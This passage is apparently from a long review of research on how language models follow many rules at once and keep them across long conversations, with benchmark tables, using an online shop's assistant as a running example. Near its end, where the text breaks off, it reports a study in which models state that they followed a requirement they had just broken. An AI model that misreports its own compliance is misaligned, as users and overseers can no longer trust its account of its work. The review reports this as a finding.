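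The models differed widely. GPT-5.5 was the strongest, and its all-rules accuracy first fell below half at seven rules. For 12 of the 15 models, this happened at three rules or fewer. The rules were hard. One required each sentence to be longer than the last, and another banned a letter of the alphabet. Llama 3.1 405B is almost six times as large as Llama 3.1 70B, but its all-rules accuracy across all rule counts was only slightly higher (12.4% versus 11.6%). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small-tier model, scored 24.1%, ahead of the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 17.3%. The study included no open model under 10 billion parameters.

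Load also affected some rules more than others. The models always wrote the required number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but across all loads they did so 40% of the time. Compliance with a ban on a particular word was 98% when it was the only rule and 90% across all loads. If the shop's rules follow the same pattern, a longer list will reduce compliance with the 60-word limit more than with the ban on "no problem".

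### From 10 rules to 160

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested much longer lists. Five models wrote short essays under 10, 20, 40, 80, 120 or 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every list. They set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. Each of the other rules required or banned a particular word. Each model wrote 160 essays for each list length, and a program checked the essays against the rules.

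None of the five models is small as defined here. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are small-tier models. The two open Qwen models have 27 and 35 billion parameters and ran with reasoning switched off. The table shows all-rules accuracy. The prediction for 20 rules is the square of the result for 10, because $p^{20} = (p^{10})^2$.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules, predicted | 20 rules, observed | 40 rules | 80 rules |
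|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 88% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 84% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 72% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 53% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

The prediction is almost exactly right for Qwen 27B, which suggests that the model is no worse at each rule with 20 rules than with 10. Sonnet 5 scores 13 points below the prediction, so it probably became worse at each rule. The gap is much larger at 40 rules, where multiplication alone predicts 77% for Sonnet 5 but it scored 24%.

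This comparison is limited because the mix of rules changes. At 10 rules, half are the five fixed ones, which Eliav describes as harder. At 20, only a quarter are, because all ten extra rules concern single words. If these extra rules are easier, a model unaffected by the number of rules should do better than predicted. Qwen 27B only matched the prediction, so the extra rules may have hurt its performance too. The same reasoning makes Sonnet 5's shortfall stronger evidence of this effect, because the model fell below a prediction that was already too low.

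All-rules accuracy is at or near zero for all five models by 80 rules, and none produced a faultless essay at 120 or 160. The models may still have obeyed most of the rules. A model that obeys each of 80 rules 95% of the time breaks four in a typical essay and obeys all 80 in less than 2% of essays. All-rules accuracy can't distinguish this model from one that obeys half the rules.

Eliav also varied how the rules were presented. Moving them from the system prompt to the user's message changed per-rule accuracy at 160 rules by between 2 and 9 points for four of the models, raising it for two and lowering it for the other two. The layout of the list (headings and bullets, plain lines, prose or a table) made little consistent difference. The main exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose per-rule accuracy at 40 rules was 18 points lower with prose than with plain lines. Many of the failed replies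 contained no essay, only what looked like a fragment of the model's own checking. Eliav advises redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 rules rather than continuing to reword it.

### Hundreds or thousands of required words

Some widely quoted figures are much more favourable. Many come from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues ran on 20 models in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). Each model had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words, and the score was the share of those words that appeared. The score therefore measures success per rule, and only for one simple kind of rule.

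The researchers describe three patterns of decline. A few reasoning models, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed near 100% up to about 150 words or more and then fell (threshold decay). Others, such as GPT-4.1, declined steadily (linear decay). A third group fell steeply at first and then levelled off between 7% and 15% (exponential decay). Most small-tier models were in or close to this last group, as the table shows.

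| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 98% | 78% | 43% | 17% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 66% | 42% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94% | 73% | 52% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 93% | 80% | 45% | 27% |
| o4-mini, medium effort | 100% | 100% | 98% | 87% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% |

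The exceptions included the full-size GPT-4o, which fell almost as fast as the weakest small-tier models, and o4-mini, a small-tier reasoning model that beat GPT-4.1 at 250 words.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the weakest models, included a similar number of required words however long the list was: about 39 of 50, 43 of 100, 42 of 250 and 43 of 500. It also took roughly ten seconds each time, so it probably wrote a report of its usual length and fitted in as many of the words as it could. If so, its falling percentage may reflect how long a report it tends to write as much as how many rules it can keep track of.

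By 2026, the original test was too easy for frontier models. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, reran it in May of that year and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). Arize first repeated the original test on three of the older models, with results within 3 points of the published ones for short lists and about 10 points at 500 words. The new models clearly struggled only after Arize extended the vocabulary to 10,000 words.

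GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from a dip at 4,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to 5,000, but on longer lists it often used all the space for its answer on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a 5,000-word list. It also refused some requests, apparently because certain words triggered a safety filter. DeepSeek V4 Pro started to leave words out when lists reached about 750 words, and it missed nearly half the words on a 2,000-word list.

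Arize puts the new limit at about 2,000 rules, compared with 200–300 a year earlier. That figure applies only to the stronger of the four models it tested. Some of the curves are based on few replies, as Arize made only 92 requests to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek. The company said it intended to turn the results into a formal paper. It tested no small or small-tier models, so the rerun gives no evidence that they have improved as much.

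These results are consistent with Eliav's. If a model has a 99% chance of including each of 500 required words, independently of the others, it leaves out five on average and has a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of including them all. Eliav would count almost every such report as a failure. The tasks also differ, because a business report can grow to fit more required words, while Eliav's essays had to stay within a set length.

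The kind of rule makes an even bigger difference. GPT-5.5 could fit thousands of required words into a report, but more than half the time it failed to obey seven of Vasileva's rules at once. A claim that a model can follow 2,000 rules is therefore of very little use to the shop unless the shop's rules are as simple as "include this word" and it can accept a few breaches in every reply.

### Measuring a model's instruction capacity

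Kutomanov designed a test in which the number of rules can grow without changing what each rule requires. Each rule tells the model to replace every occurrence of one word with another, such as "lake" with "stone", in a text of random nouns. No rule affects another, and each replacement has only one right answer. Each place where a rule applies counts as a separate trial. GPT-4o mini, a small-tier model from July 2024, received 2,958 of these tasks, with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words, for a total of 642,430 trials.

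Kutomanov ran enough trials to separate effects that other tests mix together. Each doubling of the list reduced the odds of a correct replacement by about a third, other conditions being equal. How often the rules applied also mattered. With eight rules, the model made about half of the replacements correctly in a text with only eight different words, but almost all of them in a text with 64 different words, even though the second text was longer. Load therefore depends on how often rules apply as well as how many there are. For example, the shop's 60-word limit applies to every reply, while its refund rule may apply to one conversation in fifty.

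In about a third of the tasks, the model also lost its place in the text, for example by skipping lines or stopping early, and every later replacement counted as wrong. Longer texts and more frequent replacements made this more likely, but a longer list of rules did not when text length and replacement frequency stayed the same.

Kutomanov's "instruction capacity" combines the effects of the rules into one number. It uses log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, a scale on which the separate effects can be added up. Under the easiest conditions (the start of the answer, a short text and few replacements), GPT-4o mini's log-odds could fall by 13.84 before accuracy dropped to 95%. Each extra rule uses up part of this reserve, both because the list is longer and because the model applies later rules less well. The total cost of *m* rules is approximately:

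$$C(m) = 0.43\log_2 m + \sum_{r=2}^{m} 0.041\,(r^{0.74}-1)$$

The capacity is the number of rules at which this cost reaches 13.84. GPT-4o mini's capacity is about 37 to 38 rules, with a margin of error of about 6. It drops to 18 to 19 when every word in the text needs replacing.

The capacity is better understood as an index for comparing models on the same test. It does not mean that the model got 95% of replacements right with 37 rules, because the formula adds up the penalties for all the rules on the list, whereas any one replacement depends only on the length of the list and the position of its own rule. For the 37th rule, those two effects together use less than 3 of the 13.84. By Kutomanov's own equations, the model would apply that rule correctly far more than 95% of the time under the easiest conditions.

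The experiment shows that list length, position and frequency of use can be measured separately, and anyone can recalculate the results from the published data. So far, only one model has a published capacity, so the experiment can't show how capacity changes with size. Kutomanov sees no reason to assume that other models follow the same equations. Word replacements also differ from most rules that businesses write, because they require no judgement about whether a rule applies and never have to fit together in a sensible reply to a customer.

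### Where a rule stands in the list

The order of the rules probably matters little for lists as short as the shop's, although people who write long prompts often put the most important rules first. Vasileva tested up to 12 rules in random order and found almost no relationship between a rule's position and whether the models obeyed it. In Kutomanov's test, GPT-4o mini applied the first eight rules about equally well.

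Order matters more in longer lists. GPT-4o mini's odds of applying rules 65 to 128 correctly were about a third of its odds for the first rule, and they did not recover at the end of the list. Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared error rates for the first and last thirds of their word lists. The two rates were similar for short lists. The difference was greatest at around 150 to 200 words, where models were clearly more likely to leave out later words, and it shrank beyond 300, where they were leaving out words throughout the list. At 100 words, the small-tier model GPT-4.1 mini had an error rate more than three times as high for the last third as for the first.

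Small open models may favour different positions in a list than larger models do. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment with lists of 3 to 20 required words, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B more often included words from early in the list, while Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B favoured later ones. In another study Kutomanov cites, models of several sizes did better when the hardest rules came first. A shop using a small model should therefore try its list in more than one order before relying on the usual advice to put the most important rule at the top.

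## Keeping a rule over a long conversation

Tests of rule load usually score a single reply, which the model writes right after reading its rules. Retention is how well the model keeps following those rules over successive turns, so testing it takes a whole conversation. A turn is one user message and the model's reply.

Researchers measure retention by comparing accuracy at the first turn, $A_1$, with accuracy at a later turn, $A_t$. They can express the result in two ways:

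$$\text{loss in points} = A_1 - A_t \qquad\qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{A_t}{A_1}$$

Suppose a small model's accuracy falls from 60% to 30% and a large model's falls from 95% to 65%. Both lose 30 points, but the small model keeps half of its starting accuracy and the large one keeps 68%. The difference between starting low and falling fast also matters to the shop, because a short trial will catch a model that starts low but not one that starts well and falls fast, which will then fail with real customers.

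### What else grows with the conversation

Three things tend to increase together as a conversation goes on:

- the number of turns since someone stated the rule
- the number of tokens in the context
- the number of rules in force.

They can also change separately. A customer who pastes in a long delivery notice adds thousands of tokens in one turn, and a customer who asks for replies in Spanish adds a rule. If all three grow at once in a test, a reader can't tell from a drop in accuracy which one caused it.

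Early tests were also too short to show much about how well models retain a rule. Multi-IF (He et al., 2024) extended IFEval to three-turn conversations and added a new instruction at each turn. It therefore tests whether a model can take on new requirements more than whether it can keep an old one.

### Fifty turns with rules from real chats

Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *SEQUOR*. They ran 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each with 11 models. They took their rules from a collection of a million real chatbot conversations. A language model extracted the requirements that users had typed, and filters reduced these to 1,446 rules, such as avoiding the word "and", writing two paragraphs or replying in Azerbaijani. One filter removed most of the rules that a model would have obeyed anyway, by keeping only those that small models broke in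 at least 70% of replies when not asked to follow them.

The simulated users are 200 invented people, each with 50 questions about their day. No question depends on an earlier answer, so the rules are the only part of the history that the model needs. The researchers introduced the rules in five ways, which they call regimes:

- **Single.** One rule applies from the first turn to the last.
- **Tuples.** Three rules apply from the first turn to the last.
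- **Replace.** One rule applies at a time, and a new one takes its place every 5 or 10 turns.
- **Add.** The conversation starts with one rule, and a second and third join it at intervals of 5 or 10 turns.
- **Everything.** The user adds and replaces rules at irregular intervals.

The researchers measured all-rules accuracy at each turn. The judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, was slightly too strict. In a trial, it correctly labelled 98.8% of replies that broke a rule but only 88.3% of those that obeyed one, so the true accuracies may be somewhat higher than reported. This strictness is unlikely to explain a fall in accuracy over time, because the judge assessed each reply separately.

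Accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by an average of 26 points with one rule, 38 points with three rules from the start and 63 points with rules added over time. These losses are almost certainly percentage points, although Canaverde and colleagues write them as percentages, because nearly all the results for individual models are multiples of 0.5, and one conversation in 200 is 0.5%. The abstract gives drops of about 11%, 40% and 9%, which roughly match those of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rather than the average.

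The table shows the loss in points for each model. The columns for replaced and added rules use the 10-turn interval.

| Model | Single | Tuples | Replace | Add | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 93.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.5 | 28.5 | 23.0 | 71.5 | 34.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34.0 | 54.0 | 14.5 | 81.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 23.5 | 35.5 | 67.5 | 32.0 |
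| Gemma 3 27B | 40.0 | 54.5 | 19.0 | 78.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 15.0 | 30.5 | 21.5 | 65.5 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0 | 44.5 | 18.0 | 72.0 | 22.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 | 59.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.0 | 33.0 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.5 | 16.5 | 9.3 | 40.5 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10.5 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 40.0 | 9.0 |

The two small models behave very differently. Gemma 3 4B has the largest loss in four of the five columns. To lose 93.5 points, it must have obeyed its first rule in at least 187 of the 200 conversations and all three rules in at most 13 by the last turn. The Single regime also begins with one randomly chosen rule, so the model's accuracy there probably started at a similar level and ended at around 40–45%. A shop that tested this model only on opening questions would greatly overestimate how well it follows rules later in a conversation.

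With a single rule, Qwen3 4B lost 12.5 points, less than Llama 3.3 70B (30) or GPT-OSS-120B (35.5). The two larger Qwen models lost 15 and 16 points, but with 200 conversations per model, such small differences could be chance. The larger Qwen models did better when the rules changed. In the Everything regime, the 4B model lost 34 points, the 30B model 27 and the 235B model 13.

Models that lose little accuracy don't always score high. GLM-4.7-Flash lost the least accuracy with one rule, but only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 235B stayed above 70% throughout the Everything regime. Most of the others were below 60% by the last turn. A small-tier model like Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite can therefore retain rules better than open models with over 100 billion parameters, but its accuracy at turn 50 was still below 60% in both the Tuples and Add regimes.

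Differences in conversation length don't explain the differences between models. With one rule, Gemma 3 4B's conversations averaged 27,000 tokens, among the shortest in the study, while Qwen3 4B's averaged 42,000. GPT-OSS-120B wrote much longer replies, and its conversations averaged 95,000 tokens. When a model ran out of context, as some did, the researchers' software dropped the oldest text, which could include the rule. (An agent can lose a rule in a similar way when software summarises its history to save space.) But GPT-OSS-120B also lost 41 points in the Everything regime, where the user had stated every current rule within the previous 15 turns.

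Accuracy in the Add regime dropped whenever a new rule arrived, so the number of rules clearly contributes to the losses. But it can't fully explain them, because accuracy with all three rules in force was lower than in the Tuples regime, which also has three rules. This was true even though two of the Add rules were more recent. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty either retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones.

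### Why a new rule restores accuracy

In the Replace regime, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time the user cancelled the old rule and gave a new one. At turn 41, for example, the user tells the model to forget all earlier rules, gives it a new one and asks a question, all in one message. The new rule is the only one in force, although the context also contains 40 earlier turns. A long context therefore doesn't by itself prevent a model from following a rule in the latest message.

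Accuracy then tended to fall faster than it had at the start of the conversation. When rules changed every 10 turns, accuracy on the final turn, only nine turns after the last change, was 23 points below its first-turn level. In the Single regime, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points after 49 turns with the same rule. The length of the conversation therefore seems to matter mainly by making a rule harder to keep after the turn in which it arrives.

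This may be because the context still contains the cancelled rules and dozens of replies that follow them. The study didn't test this explanation, but changing the earlier replies in another experiment had a large effect.

### The influence of earlier replies

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, built a test called VerIFY in which the model writes only the last reply of a conversation. The researchers supplied the earlier turns from an existing dataset of questions and answers, so they could compare three versions of the same history: one with the replies unchanged, one with every reply edited to obey the rule, and one with every reply edited to break it.

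The test has 28 rules, with ten final questions for each, and uses conversations of 10, 25 or 50 turns. Thirteen of the rules concern style, such as starting with a given word or answering in three sentences. Most of the others ban a word or letter. Half of the final questions invite an answer that breaks the rule, such as asking for the colour of grass when "green" is banned. The rule appears in the user's first message, not in a system prompt.

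The table shows how often four models from 2024 obeyed the style rules. The first three columns of results use unedited histories.

| Model | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns | 50 turns, no rule stated | 50 turns, earlier replies obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 8% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 15% | 6% | 6% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68% | 63% | 42% | 2% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 88% |

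After 50 turns with an unedited history, the two small models obeyed the style rules no more often than if they had never received them. The larger models lost more points on this test between 10 and 50 turns, but only because the small models were already scoring far lower at 10 turns. Robinette and colleagues report no results for shorter conversations, so the small models may have scored low from the start or dropped within the first few turns.

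Scores are much higher for bans and the other non-style rules, but they are much weaker evidence that the models are following the rules. At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B obeyed these rules in 68% of replies, but it met the same requirements in 63% of replies when it hadn't been given the rules. None of the four models shows a clear benefit from having received these rules 50 turns earlier.

Earlier replies that followed the rule raised Llama 3 8B's score on style rules at 50 turns from 6% to 65%. These replies produced a score of 56% even when the rule appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model mostly continued the pattern in the history. Robinette and colleagues conclude that mentioning the rule makes no difference for the small models. This is slightly overstated, since stating the rule added about 9 points for both models.

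Bad examples also affected large models. When every earlier reply broke the rule, Llama 3 70B's accuracy over all 28 rules fell from 59% at 10 turns to 16% at 50, close to Llama 3 8B's 12%. One lapse in a real conversation is much milder than 49 in a row, but it could still make the next lapse more likely. If so, a model that breaks rules slightly more often at first would fall further behind as its mistakes accumulate in the context.

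This test's short messages help separate the effect of turn count from that of token count. The unedited 50-turn histories average about 4,700 tokens, a small fraction of the length of Canaverde and colleagues' conversations, and the small models still ignored the style rules. The researchers also tried 50-turn histories made from everyday dialogue, which average 2,800 tokens. Gemma 2 27B scored 68% on style rules with these histories and 42% with the longer ones. The other three models' scores changed by less than 10 points. Token count may therefore matter more for some models than others, although the two sets of histories also differ in content.

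The unedited histories are a harsh test because almost none of their replies follow the style rules. An assistant that follows a rule in its first few replies has a more helpful history, since it contains examples of the rule being followed. This may be why Canaverde and colleagues' models, which wrote all their own replies, kept their rules much better, though those models are also newer.

Differences in the conversation histories may also explain why the two studies disagree about restating rules. When Robinette and colleagues repeated the style rule in every user message, Llama 3 8B followed it in only 22% of replies at 50 turns. In the Replace regime, a rule in the latest message restored accuracy to its original level. The user there explicitly cancelled the old rule, whereas Llama 3 8B's history contained many replies that broke the current rule.

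### A length limit after a change of subject

A rule can also lose its effect after only a few turns. In *Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Myung (2026) tested a five-sentence limit, similar to the shop's 60-word limit. In the single-turn version, the limit and a question arrive in the same message. In the multi-turn version, the user states the limit at the start, talks about other subjects for 5 to 15 turns and then asks for something that invites a long answer, such as the entire history of the Byzantine Empire. Each version had about 100 conversations.

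| Model | Single turn | Multi-turn | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 32% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83% | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92% | 54% | 59% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 11% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 33% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 24% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 63% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 89% | 93% |

The small Qwen models started a little lower than the 32-billion-parameter version and fell further, by 52 and 56 points compared with 38. The gap between OpenAI's two models widened more. GPT-4o mini scored only 3 points below GPT-4o when the rule was in the same message as the question, but 39 points below it in conversation. Ministral 8B rarely kept to five sentences even in a single turn.

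Larger models did not always do better here either. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small-tier model, kept nearly all of its accuracy and beat GPT-4o by 26 points. Mistral Small 24B kept a slightly smaller share of its accuracy than Ministral 8B, which has a third as many parameters.

Myung concludes that conversation length was not the main cause of the failures. Accuracy varied from 15% to 40% across conversations of 5 to 11 turns, with no steady decline. Nearly all these values are below the overall multi-turn average of 39.6%, so the breakdown can't cover all the conversations and is weak evidence. But a comparison with Canaverde and colleagues' study also suggests that the number of turns is not decisive. Gemma 3 12B lost 59 points within 15 turns in Myung's study, but only 34 points over 50 turns with a single rule in theirs. The final question in Myung's study probably accounts for much of the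 difference, since it encourages a long answer several turns after the limit was set.

For the shop, a test with short, friendly questions could therefore miss the problem. A better test would have the customer chat for ten turns and then ask for a full explanation of the returns policy.

Scale AI found that retention was one of the two skills that improved most over a year on MultiChallenge, its test of frontier models. This doesn't show that small open models have improved as much. None of the retention studies described here includes the small Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 models, which may do better than their predecessors.

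### Requirements that arrive one at a time

People often reveal what they want gradually. A customer may ask for help choosing a kettle, then mention a budget, and only later say that it has to be quiet. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving a model one piece per turn. They tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the complete instruction at once. Models did almost as well as with the original wording when the same pieces arrived together in one message, so spreading the instructions over several turns caused most of the loss.

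The strongest models in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, lost roughly as large a share of their scores as Llama 3.1 8B. In Myung's results, small models usually lost more, but the tasks were different. Myung's models had to keep following one complete rule while the subject changed, whereas Laban and colleagues gave models a task in parts, and the models often settled on an answer before they had all of them. The similar losses are therefore better evidence about premature answers than about how well models retain a rule, although a customer would notice either failure.

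*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with a more changeable simulated user. In the 150 conversations of its benchmark, EvolIF, the user adds, changes and withdraws rules, moves to a new topic and returns to an old one. A program checks nine of the 12 groups of rules, and a judge model checks the other three. The conversations have no fixed length, and each ends when the user runs out of patience, which happens once the model has broken at least one current rule in each of three consecutive turns.

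GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and obeyed every rule in 14.1 of them. Gemini 3 Pro lasted 16.4 turns. The other eight models, including several very large open ones, lasted between 7.9 and 11.8 turns. All ten are large or commercial models, so the test can't show whether small models follow rules less reliably from the start or get worse faster. But great size is not enough for good retention, since Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick each obeyed every rule in only about four turns per conversation.

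A short calculation shows that failures were not spread evenly over these conversations. If each turn had the same independent probability *q* of failure, the expected number of turns before three failures in a row would be:

$$E = \frac{1-q^3}{(1-q)\,q^3}$$

GPT-5 failed in 27% of its turns. If those failures had occurred at random, at a constant rate, it would have lasted about 68 turns, more than three times as long as it did. Mistral Large 3 failed in half of its turns and would have lasted about 14 turns instead of 8. Failures must therefore have come in clusters or become more frequent as the conversation went on. Jia and colleagues favour the explanation that rules and topics accumulate until models can no longer keep track of them. Imitation of earlier mistakes, as in Robinette and colleagues' experiment, would have a similar effect.

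Jia and colleagues also report that no model recovered in more than 30% of the turns that followed a failure, and call this a widespread lack of resilience. The figure is low partly because of how the test ends. Every conversation finishes with three failures in a row, so at least two of the turns that follow a failure must also be failures, however good the model is. GPT-5 failed about five times per conversation, so even if it had recovered from all its other failures, its rate would have been only about one half. Its actual rate of 29% is still low compared with that maximum, but much less so than compared with 100%.

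The user's patience also has a large effect on the results. If conversations had ended at the first failure, GPT-5's score for sustained obedience, which gives partial credit for partly correct turns, would have been 7.0 turns instead of 17.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's would have been 2.0 instead of 5.2. For a shop whose customers leave after one bad reply, how soon the first failure comes matters more than how long a model can keep a conversation going.

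### Two hundred turns without a lapse

One experiment found no decline. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, including a project's codename and an order never to reveal a secret key. Each later user message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes false text, followed by a request for a summary or a question that depended on the original 12 items.

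GPT-4o still had all 12 right when the researchers stopped its conversation at turn 142, and DeepSeek had all 12 right through turn 200. When the user tried to change the project's name, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification. Ma and Liu had expected the models to start forgetting after a few dozen turns. Their result is good evidence that a long, distracting conversation doesn't always make a model forget what it read at the start.

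But this test was easier than the others because most of the 12 items were facts that the model had to repeat in response to each new message. A model that restates the facts in every reply also keeps a recent copy of them near the end of its context. An assistant that obeys the shop's ban on "no problem" never mentions the phrase, so its replies add no copy of the rule to the context.

The models may even have needed the copies to retain the facts. Ma and Liu write that every conversation fitted in the models' contexts, but 200 messages of the stated size would contain 80,000 to 160,000 words, not counting replies. If the earliest messages did drop out, the models could have retained the facts only by repeating them.

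In Myung's test, GPT-4o broke the five-sentence limit in 37% of conversations, none longer than 15 turns. It could evidently retain 12 facts over 142 turns and still fail to apply one simple rule after a few changes of subject. Ma and Liu tested no small models, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model with 4 or 8 billion parameters could even repeat the facts as well.

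## Remembering a rule without applying it

When an assistant breaks a rule late in a conversation, the rule is usually still in its context, and the assistant may state it perfectly if a customer asks. For example, the online shop's assistant might correctly tell a customer that a manager must approve any refund over £50. Two messages later, when the customer complains about an £80 kettle, it might promise a refund without that approval.

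Recall is being able to restate a rule when asked, and application is acting on it when nobody mentions it. In this example recall works and application fails, but the reverse also happens. An assistant may keep every reply under 60 words yet fail to mention the limit when a customer asks for its instructions. It may write short replies by default or continue the pattern of its earlier replies, or it may remember the limit but refuse to disclose its system prompt. A model may therefore still have a rule after failing a recall test, or break the rule after passing one.

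Recalling a rule is usually easier than applying it. If a model's context includes a limit on refunds, a question about that limit points to the right sentence, and the model only has to find and copy it. When a customer complains about a kettle, the model must connect the complaint to the limit without being prompted, and then write a reply that doesn't promise a refund the limit rules out.

### Asking two copies of the same conversation

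Asking a model to state its rule before giving it a task reminds it of the rule. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, avoid this by copying the conversation. One copy continues with the next task and the other with a request to list all active instructions, so neither answer can affect the other.

Each test in StateTrack-Bench gives a model one rule at the start of a conversation, followed by related questions that don't repeat it. For example, a user asks for exactly three bullet points in every response and later wants the pros and cons of several approaches, which invites a longer answer. The rules cover numbers, formats, personas, facts to remember and conditions. Each of seven models took 125 tests, spread over depths of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12 turns. A judge model, GPT-5.4, gave credit only if the answer both obeyed the rule and dealt with the question.

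| Model | Passed, all depths | Passed, turn 3 | Passed, turn 12 | Failures | Failures with the rule correctly restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.4% | 96% | 100% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 96.0% | 92% | 96% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.2% | 92% | 96% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.4% | 100% | 96% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.4% | 92% | 88% | 12 | 10 |
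| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 64% | 54% | 47 | 43 |

In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still state the rule. Gemini accounts for more than half of the failures, but without it the share is similar, at 27 of 32 (84.4%).

Average retention barely fell, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. The small-tier models did no worse than the larger ones, and two of them had the highest scores. Their lead means little, because the differences among the top five models are not statistically significant. GPT-5.4-mini's second place is also doubtful, because its scores in the paper's breakdown by kind of rule average about 89%, compared with 94% for GPT-5.4. The study included no open model under 10 billion parameters.

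### How firm the 88.6% figure is

The main score fails an answer if it either breaks the rule or neglects the question. To separate these failures, Zhu and Yuan scored another 70 answers, ten per model, on the rule and the task separately. Thirteen answers broke the rule, and the model could restate it in only three of those cases. In ten other cases, the model obeyed the rule but didn't restate it.

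Nearly all of this reversal comes from two models. Claude restated its rule in one conversation out of ten and Gemini in none, although Gemini had done so in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. At least some of the missing answers were refusals. In one published example, Claude followed a rule about ending with a word count but declined to say what its instructions were. The smaller test confirms that recall and application can each fail alone, but it remains uncertain how common each failure usually is relative to the other.

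A third test covered longer conversations with six of the models, excluding Gemini. They obeyed numerical, format and conditional rules 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The models failed in seven of the 72 conversations at turn 50, but could restate the rule each time. Five of these failures involved rules that require counting something in the reply, as the shop's 60-word limit does. In those five, the model could state the right number but didn't meet it, so better memory would probably not have helped.

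GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4 tied at turn 50, as did the two DeepSeek models. But each model had only 12 conversations at that depth, so a single failure changes its score by 8 points.

### Restating the rule before every reply

Repeating a rule may help a model that can find the rule but doesn't use it. Zhu and Yuan tested this with a method called structured state anchoring. Software adds a block listing the active rules before each turn and rewrites each rule as a condition that the software can check. If the model's reply fails the check, the software asks for a new one, up to twice.

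At turn 12, the full method raised Gemini's score from 54.0% to 78.4%, while an ordinary reminder raised it to 65.6%. With the full method, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 8 points, and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus, already at 96%, gained about 3 and 2.

On average, 62% of the improvement came from adding the block of rules, 14% from rewriting them as checkable conditions, and 24% from checking and retrying. The paper describes these as shares of all lost compliance, but they add up to 100% even though Gemini recovered only about half of what it had lost. Retries give a model more chances to succeed, so the gain from checking and retrying is not evidence that the model applies the rule better on its first attempt.

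The method can also make a model follow a rule that no longer applies. In 35 conversations where the user had changed or withdrawn a rule, models followed the old version once when given only the conversation, 26 times when also given an outdated block of rules, and never when the block was up to date. So if the shop raises its refund limit to £75, it must also update the reminder.

### Confirming a rule while breaking it

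A model may even state that it has followed a rule it has just broken. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to develop research proposals over six turns. Each proposal had to meet five to eight firm requirements, such as a budget, while the user kept asking for more novelty or another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the requirements. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average.

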